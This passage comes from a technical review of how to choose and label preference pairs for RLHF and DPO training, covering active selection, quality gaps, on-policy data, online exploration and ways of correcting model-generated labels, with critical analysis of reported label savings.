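*Less is More* (2025) combines the measures differently. It found only a weak correlation between the implicit gap and a reward model's gap, and it gives low priority to any pair with a small gap by either measure. It would therefore reject many of the pairs that Huang and colleagues value most. *AIR* (2025) recommends moderate gaps of 2 or 3 points between a judge model's grades, arguing that smaller gaps are noisy and that pairs with larger gaps are too easy.

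### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares these ideas most broadly. Most of the other studies select from existing pairs, but this one chooses which two answers to pair from those that 30 open models, from 12 families, give to each prompt. It runs the usual selection loop of active methods. A set of small reward models predicts a score for each answer. The average prediction is the estimate r, and the disagreement among the models gives its uncertainty s. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers, and a judge model grades both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the higher average grade becomes the preferred one.

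Melikidze and colleagues designed two rules that look for large predicted gaps. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two plausible sets of scores, then takes the best answer according to one and the worst according to the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible:

(r_A + c · s_A) − (r_B − c · s_B)

Suppose c is 1 and three answers have estimated scores of 3 ± 0.5, 2 ± 2 and 0 ± 0.2. The gap between the first and third could plausibly be as large as 3.7, and the gap between the second and third as large as 4.2. DeltaUCB therefore compares the second and third answers, although the first has the highest estimate.

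They also tested three bandit methods, which come from research on finding the best option in few trials. InfoMax chooses the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB look for the best answers and compare those. The remaining methods don't learn from earlier labels. MaxMin has the judge grade all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen follows the delta learning hypothesis and always marks the answer from Qwen 3 32B as better than the one from Qwen 3 0.6B.

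For each method, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and separately trained a reward model. The DPO column gives the average gain on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended conversation, where 0.01 is 1 percentage point. The last column gives the reward model's gain on the benchmark RewardBench 2.

| Selection method | Answers to judge per prompt | Mean gain after DPO | Reward model gain |
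|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| DRTS (large gap) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (large gap) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax (bandit) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (bandit) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (bandit) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

The two large-gap rules gained more than twice as much as random selection, while all three bandit methods gained less. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as meaningful. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers but paired them with each other, leaving too little difference for DPO to learn from. MaxMin found the largest gaps but did slightly worse than DRTS, which also suggests that a larger gap stops helping after a point.

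More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model's bias toward length or style can affect the result. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS still gained more, with an average of 0.083 compared with 0.036 for random selection.

DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed those trained on 60,000 pairs selected randomly or by the bandit methods, a label-efficiency ratio of at least 6. Reward models improved more slowly. They needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a ratio of about 1.5 if the full dataset has 60,000 pairs.

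These figures count only the labels on the selected pairs. To make so many experiments practical, Melikidze and colleagues had generated and graded 1.8 million answers in advance, one from each of 30 models for each of 60,000 prompts. A project that wanted 5,000 human comparisons would not need the advance grading, but it would still have to generate 150,000 answers, 30 for each comparison. The labels would cost $6,500 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 each. The savings might also be different with people, because a single judge model supplied all the labels.

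### Clear pairs without labels

DeltaQwen had the highest DPO score in the table and used no labels, which complicates the claim that choosing clear comparisons makes labels more useful. When one answer is obviously better, the label is predictable, so collecting it adds little information. Much of DRTS's gain may therefore have come from pairing good answers with bad ones rather than from the judge's labels.

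DeltaQwen was much less reliable outside DPO. It produced the worst reward model in the table, and Melikidze and colleagues found that it also did poorly with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods with both. They blame DeltaQwen's lack of variety, since all its answers come from the same two models.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how this can go wrong. Suppose a larger model uses headings in a share p_A of its answers and a smaller model in a share p_B. Someone who guessed which answer was preferred just by looking for headings would be right with probability

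½ + ½ · |p_A − p_B|

If the better model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the weaker model in 30%, a guess that the answer with headings came from the better model is right 75% of the time, with ties broken at random. This holds however many pairs the dataset contains. The language model can then learn to write headings instead of better answers. The shortcut is less useful with a varied pool of models, because the model that uses more headings isn't always the better one.

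In their experiments, training OLMo2-1B-SFT on judge-ranked answers from many models raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on pairs from just two models lowered it by an average of 0.1 points across several choices of the two models. Six other models showed a similar pattern. For most of the models trained, drawing answers from more models recovered part of the loss, even without a judge.

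This conflicts with DeltaQwen's strong result on Tülu, especially because Curci and colleagues included Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B among their pairs. They used different prompts and mostly older or smaller models, but neither difference clearly explains why the same two models helped in one study and not in the other. A team that relies on model size instead of labels should at least use several pairs of models.

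Training on pairs that differ in quality may also teach a model something other than the intended difference. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical solutions. The model scored 57.26% when the preferred solution was correct and the rejected one wrong, and 56.63% when the pairs were reversed, so the correctness of the final answers made almost no difference to what it learned.

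### The quality of the preferred answer

Pan and colleagues argue that an effect researchers have attributed to the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers comes mostly from better preferred answers. A larger gap usually means both a better preferred answer and a worse rejected one. To separate the two effects, they used a reward model to sort several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality, then changed one answer in the pair at a time.

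Tülu's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose more when the preferred answers got better than when the rejected answers got worse. When the best answer was always preferred, replacing a good rejected answer with the worst one raised the win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the worst answer was always rejected, replacing a poor preferred answer with the best one raised it from 25.8% to 36.5%. In another test, improving the preferred answers while keeping the average gap between preferred and rejected answers about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred answers the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

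These results seem to contradict the delta learning results, where improving the preferred answers stopped helping once they were about as good as the model's own. Both teams started with the same Tülu model, so the starting point can't explain the difference. The choice of benchmark may explain some of it, because Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks. In one of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, improving the preferred answers added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 on school mathematics.

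In both studies, widening an already large gap brought little benefit. In the bandit results, good preferred answers paired with similar rejected ones did worse than random pairs. A project therefore needs some minimum gap, but beyond that it may gain more from having better models write the answers, which takes computing time but no additional labels.

### Best-of-N pairing

Best-of-N pairing is a simple way to get both a better preferred answer and a larger gap between it and the rejected one. A model writes N answers to a prompt, someone picks the best, and a random one of the others (or the worst) becomes the rejected answer. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

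Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed how N affects a reward model. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. In the version they could solve exactly, where the rejected answer is a fresh random draw, the reward model learns a score difference of approximately

N · log(F(y) / F(y′))

For answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles, this difference is 1.2 when N is 2 and 9.4 when N is 16. The larger difference is easier to learn from a few labels. But as N grows, almost every comparison involves one of the very best answers, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons between mediocre ones. They advise using a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful.

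On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but picking the best of 16 answers takes more work than picking the better of two. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that it takes log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16, which would make the total 8,192 comparisons in both cases. This estimate is too low, because log₂ N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A tournament of 16 answers has 15 matches, which would bring the total for N = 16 to 30,720 comparisons.

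Best-of-N pairing saves human labels only if people can pick the best of many answers at a glance, as they might with images, or if a judge model does most of the sorting. A project that ran tournaments could train on all 15 results instead of one pair.

### Learning from the strength of a preference

A project can train the reward model on how large the gap in each pair seems to be, instead of selecting pairs by their gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of a preference from signals such as how many annotators agreed, how quickly someone chose, or whether they called the preference slight or clear.

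These signals are hard to compare across people, since a slow choice by one annotator may be a fast one by another. ResponseRank therefore compares them only within groups, for example among one annotator's choices. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and puts an artificial item with a score of zero at the bottom. Training then makes this order as probable as possible. If d₁ and d₂ are the reward model's score differences for a strong and a weak preference, the probability of the order is

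[e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1)] · [e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)]

With differences of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. If the model reverses the two differences, the probability falls to 0.24 × 0.88 = 0.22. When a group has only one comparison, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model, so a project can mix comparisons with and without strength information.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Using agreement among the four as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points, and the reward model matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' stated strength of preference added only 0.6 points, which chance could explain. Response time did not help, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

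The 30% saving applies to projects that already collect four judgments per pair. A project that collects only one cannot measure agreement, and getting three more judgments per pair would cost far more than the method saves. Asking annotators how strong their preference is would be much cheaper, but the evidence for it is weak.

### Reward models and direct training

The results may conflict because the right gap in quality between the two answers depends on what is being trained. A reward model has to rank answers of similar quality, so it might need close comparisons. DPO might instead need clear examples of what to move toward and away from, because it changes the language model directly.

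The evidence does not support this division. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the large-gap rules beat random selection for both reward models and DPO. Best-of-N pairing also helped reward models by making the gaps larger, at least when the number of pairs was the same. Qi and colleagues' low-gap pairs also beat random ones for both reward models and DPO.

DPO and reward models do differ in how much variety they need. DeltaQwen's pairs, which came from only two models, were excellent for DPO on Tülu but poor for reward models. Random selection was weak for DPO but respectable for reward models. Reward models also needed several times more pairs than DPO did before their performance levelled off. A reward model has to score whatever a language model might write, so it makes sense that it needs a wider range of examples.

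The choice of measure explains more of the conflict. Most of the evidence for clear comparisons concerns gaps in quality as scored by a judge or reward model, while the evidence for close ones concerns gaps in the language model's own preferences, or implicit gaps. A pair can be clear by one measure and close by the other, and Huang and colleagues found such pairs the most useful. The failure of Oh and colleagues' active rule, which chose pairs with large implicit gaps, also fits this explanation. Selective DPO is an exception, because it improved results by dropping pairs with small implicit gaps.

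The available contrasts also depend on which models wrote the answers. With answers from 30 models of very different ability, a project can select pairs with a large gap in quality for almost any prompt. If one model writes all the answers, most pairs will be fairly close whatever the selection rule, and the project may have to add answers from a weaker model to get a clear contrast.

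## Labelling the model's own current outputs

A project that buys comparisons also has to decide which model writes the answers. It can use the many answers from other models in public datasets, or have the model in training write new ones for people to judge. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report that a method of the second kind matched the result of 200,000 ordinary labels with fewer than 20,000, and they project a thousandfold reduction in labels at larger budgets. Other studies have found that labelling the model's own current answers helps with some models and tasks but not others.

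### On-policy, off-policy and online

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over answers. On-policy answers come from the model being trained or a recent version of it, and off-policy answers come from other models or from people. Online training keeps adding new answers, while offline training uses a fixed collection.

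Papers disagree about how recent a version of the model has to be for its answers to count as on-policy. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses the term for answers from the model as it was before preference training. In traditional reinforcement learning, these answers would be off-policy as soon as training had changed the model. Under the *SIMPLEMIX* definition, training can be both on-policy and offline.

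Papers also differ in where the labels for "online" training come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a model trained on the original labels to judge new answers, so online training requires only computing time and no new human labels. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people label new answers in every round, which uses up a project's label budget.

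| Set-up | Who writes the answers | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Other models | People or judge models, before the project began |
| One round of labelling before DPO | The starting model | People, once |
| RLHF with a fixed reward model | The current model | A reward model trained on earlier labels |
| Online training with human feedback | The current model | People, throughout training |

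### What labels on current answers correct

Suppose a model invents a reference in 20% of its answers. If people compare 1,000 pairs of its answers, about 320 pairs will contain one answer with an invented reference and one without. Each of those labels can teach the model to stop inventing references. If training reduces the error to 2% of answers, a new set of 1,000 pairs will contain only about 39 such pairs, and more of the labels will concern other faults. The contents of a public dataset stay the same as the model changes, and may include no invented references.

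*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a simple version of this argument for DPO. One training step makes an answer more probable if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model's own probabilities imply, and less probable if it wins a smaller share. The change is larger when the difference between the two shares is larger. If an answer never appears in the data, its probability stays the same, so a bad habit that the dataset misses can survive training.

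The proof treats every answer as separate, but in a real network similar answers share weights. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single comparison, an answer similar to the preferred one also became more probable. Off-policy data can therefore correct an error indirectly if the data contains errors of the same kind.

Labels on current answers go out of date as training changes the model, because they increasingly describe answers it no longer writes. No public dataset can supply fresh labels for a model still in training, so the project has to buy them and coordinate the annotators' work with the training. Asghari and colleagues updated their model after every 64 labels. The Skywork project's annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, and at that pace the same schedule would mean an update about once every working hour.

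### Early comparisons of online and offline training

In 2024, Tang and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tested how much labelling a model's current answers helps when the number of labels stays the same. They used four sets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general conversations. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the simulated annotator and relabelled each set.

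Offline training used these relabelled comparisons directly. Online training first used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled new answers from the language model throughout training. Both methods used the IPO loss, an alternative to DPO. The researchers compared win rates at equal KL divergence, when the models had moved equally far from their starting point.

Online training generally did better at the same divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Both methods started with the same labels, so a project may be able to get some of the benefit of using the model's current answers without buying more labels.

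To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every answer from an online run and trained another model on the same data in random order. This did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the conversation dataset. Training offline on answers from the final, much better online model also brought little improvement. The benefit seems to come mostly from judging answers at about the time the model writes them. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that a project does not need to update the model after every label.

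The smaller preference model became less accurate as the language model's answers became less like those in the original comparisons, which is a reason to collect some new labels during training instead of relying only on the first set. The language models in most of these experiments had only 770 million parameters, and Tang and colleagues caution that they did not test state-of-the-art models.

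Using small artificial problems as well as language models, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that how much it helps to train on a model's current answers depends on how often the starting model already writes the best ones. If it writes them often, offline training can work well. If it rarely writes them, a fixed sample of its answers will contain few examples, but on-policy training can move toward them in steps, sampling from a slightly better model each time.

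Tajwar and colleagues also found that lowering the probability of bad answers works better than only imitating good ones, and that this adds to the benefit of on-policy sampling. DPO lowers that probability, unlike SFT on the preferred answers. As in the study by Tang and colleagues, a reward model judged the new answers. Tajwar and colleagues point out that such training is still offline with respect to human feedback.

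### When other models' answers work better

Later studies found exceptions. Li and Khashabi used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the answers. For the off-policy data, they used 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with two answers from a pool of other models. For the on-policy data, the starting model answered the same prompts. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model chose the preferred and rejected answers in both sets.

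With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy and off-policy data gave almost equal length-controlled win rates averaged over the whole AlpacaEval 2 benchmark (27.3% and 27.9%), but the results varied by task. The win rate with on-policy data was higher for mathematics (by 5.72 points) and coding (by 7.02), and lower for creative writing (by 2.85) and personal recommendations (by 3.29).

The pattern is plausible, since a model that makes arithmetic mistakes needs feedback on those mistakes, while a model that always tells the same kind of story may need examples of other kinds. But AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, split across categories. With 200 prompts in a category, chance could easily move a win rate by 3 points, so the losses on open-ended tasks are less certain than the gains in mathematics and coding.

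Mixing off-policy and on-policy data in equal parts worked better than using either alone. With the same number of pairs, the mixture raised Llama's win rate to 29.4%. Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached 20.6% with the mixture, compared with 14.2% with off-policy data and 15.2% with on-policy data. A project could therefore combine free public comparisons with labels on its own model's answers, although Li and Khashabi did not test a mixture with only about a thousand on-policy pairs.

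The stage of training matters as well as the task. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's answers or the model's own in each round. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets of answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before training | One round, off-policy | One round, on-policy | Off-policy, then on-policy |
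|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

In the first round, on-policy data improved Llama three times as much as off-policy data did, but improved Zephyr less than half as much. After an off-policy round, on-policy data added 12.5 points for Zephyr, compared with 3.0 for more off-policy data. Llama did best with two on-policy rounds, reaching 44.5%.

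Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. A lightly trained model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, but its own answers don't vary enough. Once it has learned this, it gains more from high-quality answers close to what it already writes. Phi-2 never reached the second stage in their experiments.

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference using answers from a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. These answers worked better than on-policy ones for an only lightly fine-tuned Mistral model, but worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which their developers had already aligned.

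Wang and colleagues then combined the two sources within each answer by having the stronger model write the first two to eight tokens and the model in training write the rest. This kept most of the text on-policy but gave it a better start. Training Gemma-2-9B-it on these answers produced a 60.8% win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and worked better than training on purely on-policy or off-policy answers.

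These results suggest that a project starting from a lightly trained model should use public comparisons first and save its label budget for the model's later answers, while one starting from a finished assistant can label current answers from the beginning. All three studies used reward models as annotators and labelled far more pairs than a small project could buy, so a pilot with a few hundred labels would be a sensible check.

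### How label needs grow with the reward range

The theory of online RLHF gives another reason to keep comparing the language model's current answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a good answer and an even better one will both beat a much worse opponent almost every time, so those wins reveal little about which of the two is better.

Suppose the current model can write two answers to a prompt, with scores of 5 and 6, and people compare each with an old answer that scores 0. The two answers win 99.3% and 99.8% of their comparisons. The expected difference between those rates reaches twice its standard error after about 4,100 labels. If people compare the two answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 20 labels are enough.

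Chen and colleagues express the problem as an approximate formula:

error in the score ≈ error in the predicted preference / p(1 − p)

The denominator, p(1 − p), is the information in a comparison, the same quantity used in the argument for labelling close calls. An error of 0.01 in the predicted preference produces an error of 0.04 in the score gap z when the two scores are equal, but an error of 1.5 when they differ by 5. As z grows, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−z). For this reason, earlier guarantees for online RLHF require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the reward range R, the difference between the best and worst possible scores.

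Their algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids exponential growth by replacing the opponent in stages:

1. The starting model serves as the opponent.
2. In each round, the current model writes one answer, the opponent writes the other, and an annotator compares them.
3. Training fits these labels and also rewards the model for trying answers that might beat the opponent.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the improved model becomes the new opponent, and training begins another stage.

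Each stage can improve on its opponent by a constant amount, so about R stages are enough. Chen and colleagues prove that the total number of labels needed to come within ε of the best possible average reward is at most about

constant · d · R⁷ · log(M) / ε²

where d is the number of features that determine preferences and M is the number of candidate reward functions. The proof also leaves out some logarithmic factors and assumes that preference probabilities are a weighted sum of known features.

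Polynomial growth is better for a very large reward range, R, but when R is 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^R is only about 22,000. Ignoring constants, R⁷ becomes smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21, where the best answer would beat the worst in all but one of a billion comparisons. The crossover could come sooner, because some exponential bounds grow faster than e^R, but the theorem still can't be used to calculate how many labels a project should buy.

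An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the advice about opponents. They trained Llama-3-8B-SFT with ordinary iterative DPO, comparing the current model's answers either with each other or with the starting model's. After two rounds, both versions beat the starting model about 87% of the time. After three, the version trained only on current answers won 91.2% of the time, and the version trained against the starting model's answers won 89.4%. The average quality of the latter's answers had almost stopped improving because it was already beating the starting model so consistently.

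The full SE-POPO method brought a modest gain over iterative DPO. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.1% to 40.1%, and the win rate on held-out prompts from 72.4% to 73.3%. The judge for the held-out prompts was the same model that supplied the labels. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF (2025)* argues that the extra encouragement to explore may be unnecessary in theory. It proves guarantees for following the current reward estimate alone, which takes less computation.

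### Four ways to spend the same labels

Asghari and colleagues tested online training on a much larger scale. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through SFT but not RLHF. They simulated the annotator with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulated annotator scored two answers, converted the scores into a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and picked one at random according to that probability, so its labels contained some noise.

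The team had 200,000 training prompts and bought one simulated label per prompt, in batches of 64. They compared four procedures:

1. **Offline RLHF.** The starting model writes all the answers. Once the annotator has judged them, the team trains a reward model on the labels and then trains the language model against it.
2. **Periodic RLHF.** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, the team trains a new reward model and language model on all the labels so far. The new language model writes the next set of answers.
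3. **Online RLHF.** The team updates both models after every batch. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 answers, and the annotator compares two of them chosen at random.
4. **Information-directed exploration.** This works like online RLHF, but a set of reward models chooses which two of the 16 answers to compare.

The last procedure uses an ensemble of 100 members, each a pair of small networks attached to the same large reward model. Together, the pairs increase the model's size by less than 5%. Each member adds the output of a network trained on the labels to that of a random network that never changes. The random networks keep the members from agreeing on answers when the labels provide little evidence about them.

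Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm picks the one on which the ensemble's predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral", where a label would show which reading is right.

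The reward model also provides training pairs that the annotator hasn't labelled. After every batch, the language model learns from the labelled pairs and from the answers that the reward model ranks highest and lowest. It then answers another 64 prompts, and the reward model ranks those answers without the annotator. In total, the language model trains on eight ordered pairs for each label from the annotator, counting a pair and its reverse separately.

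### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal. If the reward model gives answer Y a probability p of beating answer Y′, the strength of the push toward Y is

p − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive number, the affirmative nudge. Suppose p is 0.8. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. With ε at 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25. If the two answers are equally good, both get a small push upward instead of none.

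One plausible reason the nudge helps is that lowering the probability of a bad answer does not determine which answers become more probable. Repeated reductions can move the model toward text that nobody has judged, and the nudge makes each reduction slightly smaller. A separate penalty limits how far each update can move the model from a running average of its recent weights.

The team also tried to prevent the collapse by lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint, but both gave lower win rates than the nudge. Removing the reward model and training the language model directly on the labels also did worse, though still somewhat better than offline RLHF.

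Asghari and colleagues measured the trained model's win rate, which is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated annotator would prefer its answer to the starting model's. With 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration reached a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 to match, a gain in label efficiency of at least tenfold. In their review of earlier work on active exploration, they put previous gains at two to five times.

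### From tenfold to a thousandfold

To predict what would happen with more labels, Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the win rates of both methods:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve reaches a 50% win rate, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. To calculate the saving, set the two curves equal. If offline RLHF needs m labels to match n labels with exploration, then

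(m / a_off)^(−b_off) = (n / a_exp)^(−b_exp)

Solving for m and dividing by n gives

saving = m/n = constant · n^(k − 1), where k = b_exp / b_off

If the two exponents were equal, k would be 1 and the saving would stay at 10 regardless of the number of labels. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, it must increase 100-fold while n increases 50-fold. This requires 50^(k − 1) = 100, so k is about 2.2, and the exponent for exploration must be a little more than twice the exponent for offline RLHF.

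Small changes in this ratio have a large effect on the projection:

| Ratio of exponents, k | Projected saving at 1 million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 70 times |
| 1.8 | 230 times |
| 2.2 | About 1,000 times |
| 2.5 | 3,500 times |

The projection also goes far beyond the data. There were 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so neither method could have used more than 200,000 labels. A thousandfold reduction in labels would mean that one million labels match the performance of offline RLHF with one billion, which is 5,000 times that limit.

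The curve assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. But offline RLHF may level off, because its reward model learns only from the starting model's answers. If it levelled off below the win rate that exploration reaches with a million labels, no number of offline labels would match that rate. Exploration would still have a real advantage, but the ratio of 1,000 would be meaningless. As with other flat curves, a huge ratio can arise because the baseline has almost stopped improving.

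A project with 1,500 labels cannot assume a tenfold saving. Taken literally, the same curves give a saving of 1 at about 2,800 labels and less than 1 for smaller budgets. This is not evidence that exploration would do worse, because the formula was not meant for such small numbers and predicts win rates below 50% when n is less than a.

### Reasons for caution about the tenfold result

The measured tenfold saving is much better supported than the projection, but it comes from a single simulated annotator. The same annotator also graded the results, which favours a model that has learned that annotator's preferences. The label noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, whereas real annotators have different preferences and make other kinds of mistakes. Asghari and colleagues chose a much larger model as the annotator to make its choices harder to learn, but they did not test the result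 with people.

The saving also comes from several changes combined. The best test of the ensemble's contribution is the comparison with online RLHF, which used the same nudge but chose its pairs at random. Exploration also did better than online RLHF, but the tenfold figure is relative to offline RLHF, so a project that used the online method with random pairs might get a good part of the benefit without the ensemble. Periodic RLHF is a less informative comparison at small budgets, because it kept the same source of answers until it had used 25,600 labels.

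The result would be hard to reproduce, because the prompts come from an internal Google collection and Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail for a replication. They developed all four methods by trial and error, so the comparison also depends on how much effort went into improving the offline baseline.

They support their account of slow progress in ordinary RLHF by citing *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that much more preference data brings little improvement, but the paper's finding is narrower. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on more than 200,000 prompts, using a reward model they had already trained. Scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. The extra prompts needed no human labels, so the plateau shows the limit of more training against a fixed reward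 model.

More labelled data did improve the reward models themselves. In an experiment on mathematics, Hou and colleagues varied the number of questions and the number of labelled solutions to each. Increasing either number helped, but for the same total number of labelled solutions, having more questions worked better than having more solutions to each. Developers training a reward model should therefore spread their labels over many prompts.

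They also found that the reward model's scores kept rising throughout training, even after performance on the actual tasks had levelled off. A win rate from the same simulator that supplied the labels could likewise keep rising after people had stopped noticing any improvement. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* reports that increasing the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

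### Follow-up studies

No independent replication of the tenfold saving appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* reports that encouraging exploration where earlier data are thin consistently improves on several recent methods. By contrast, Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage over random selection when they tested online DPO, although they used a different selection rule and no ensemble.

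The closest follow-up is by Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, who use an ensemble to decide which prompts need a label at all. The current model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and every reward model in the ensemble votes for its favourite. The disagreement is the entropy of the votes:

VE = −Σ v_j · log(v_j)

where v_j is the share of votes for answer j. If all the reward models choose the same answer, VE is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is 0.69, and if they split evenly among five, it is 1.61.

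An automatic threshold splits each batch of prompts into a high-disagreement group and a low-disagreement group. The annotator labels a pair of answers to each prompt in the first group. For each prompt in the second, the ensemble of reward models labels the pair it is most confident about. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the annotator's, so that they are not trained on their own errors.

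AERO also discards pairs that the individual reward models score as close to a tie, roughly those with a predicted preference between 29% and 71%. The filter is meant to remove comparisons on which people disagree, but early in training it could also remove useful ones.

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with up to about 30,000 simulated labels. For most of training, it had higher win rates than online DPO and two active exploration methods given the same number of labels. Its lead was smallest over SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble to choose pairs. They also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but with only one run.

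These win rates come from the same reward model that supplied the labels, as in the Google study. All the comparison methods were trained online, so the results support using disagreement to allocate labels but cannot confirm a tenfold reduction in labels compared with offline RLHF.

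## Replacing most human labels with model labels

In AERO, an ensemble of reward models labels the comparisons that are easy for it, and the annotator labels the rest. Other methods use models for almost all of the labelling, at one or two cents a comparison. They use a few hundred or a few thousand human labels to correct a judge model's mistakes, to seed a model that labels the rest of the data, or to check whether a judge is accurate enough to use.

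### Correcting a judge's mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, direct human effort to the comparisons that a judge model has probably got wrong. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, following a task description and written criteria.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels.
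3. For each pair, they take the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o preferred, subtract its score for the other answer, and sort the pairs by this difference, Δ.
4. They trust labels with a high Δ, reverse labels with a strongly negative Δ, and ask people to relabel some of the doubtful pairs in between.
5. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the model labels that look safest.
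6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 for several rounds, then use the last reward model to label the whole dataset.

The method works because a reward model learns the pattern that most of its labels share. If GPT-4o usually prefers the more accurate summary but sometimes misses an error, the reward model will tend to score the accurate summary higher even when GPT-4o chose the other one, which makes Δ negative. With a threshold of 3, for example, the method keeps labels with a Δ above 3 and reverses those below −3 without human review. People start labeling with the pairs just above −3.

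This method finds only mistakes that are exceptions to the pattern in the labels. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer summary, the reward model would learn the same preference, and the wrong labels would have a high Δ. As a safeguard, people check a few of the trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data.

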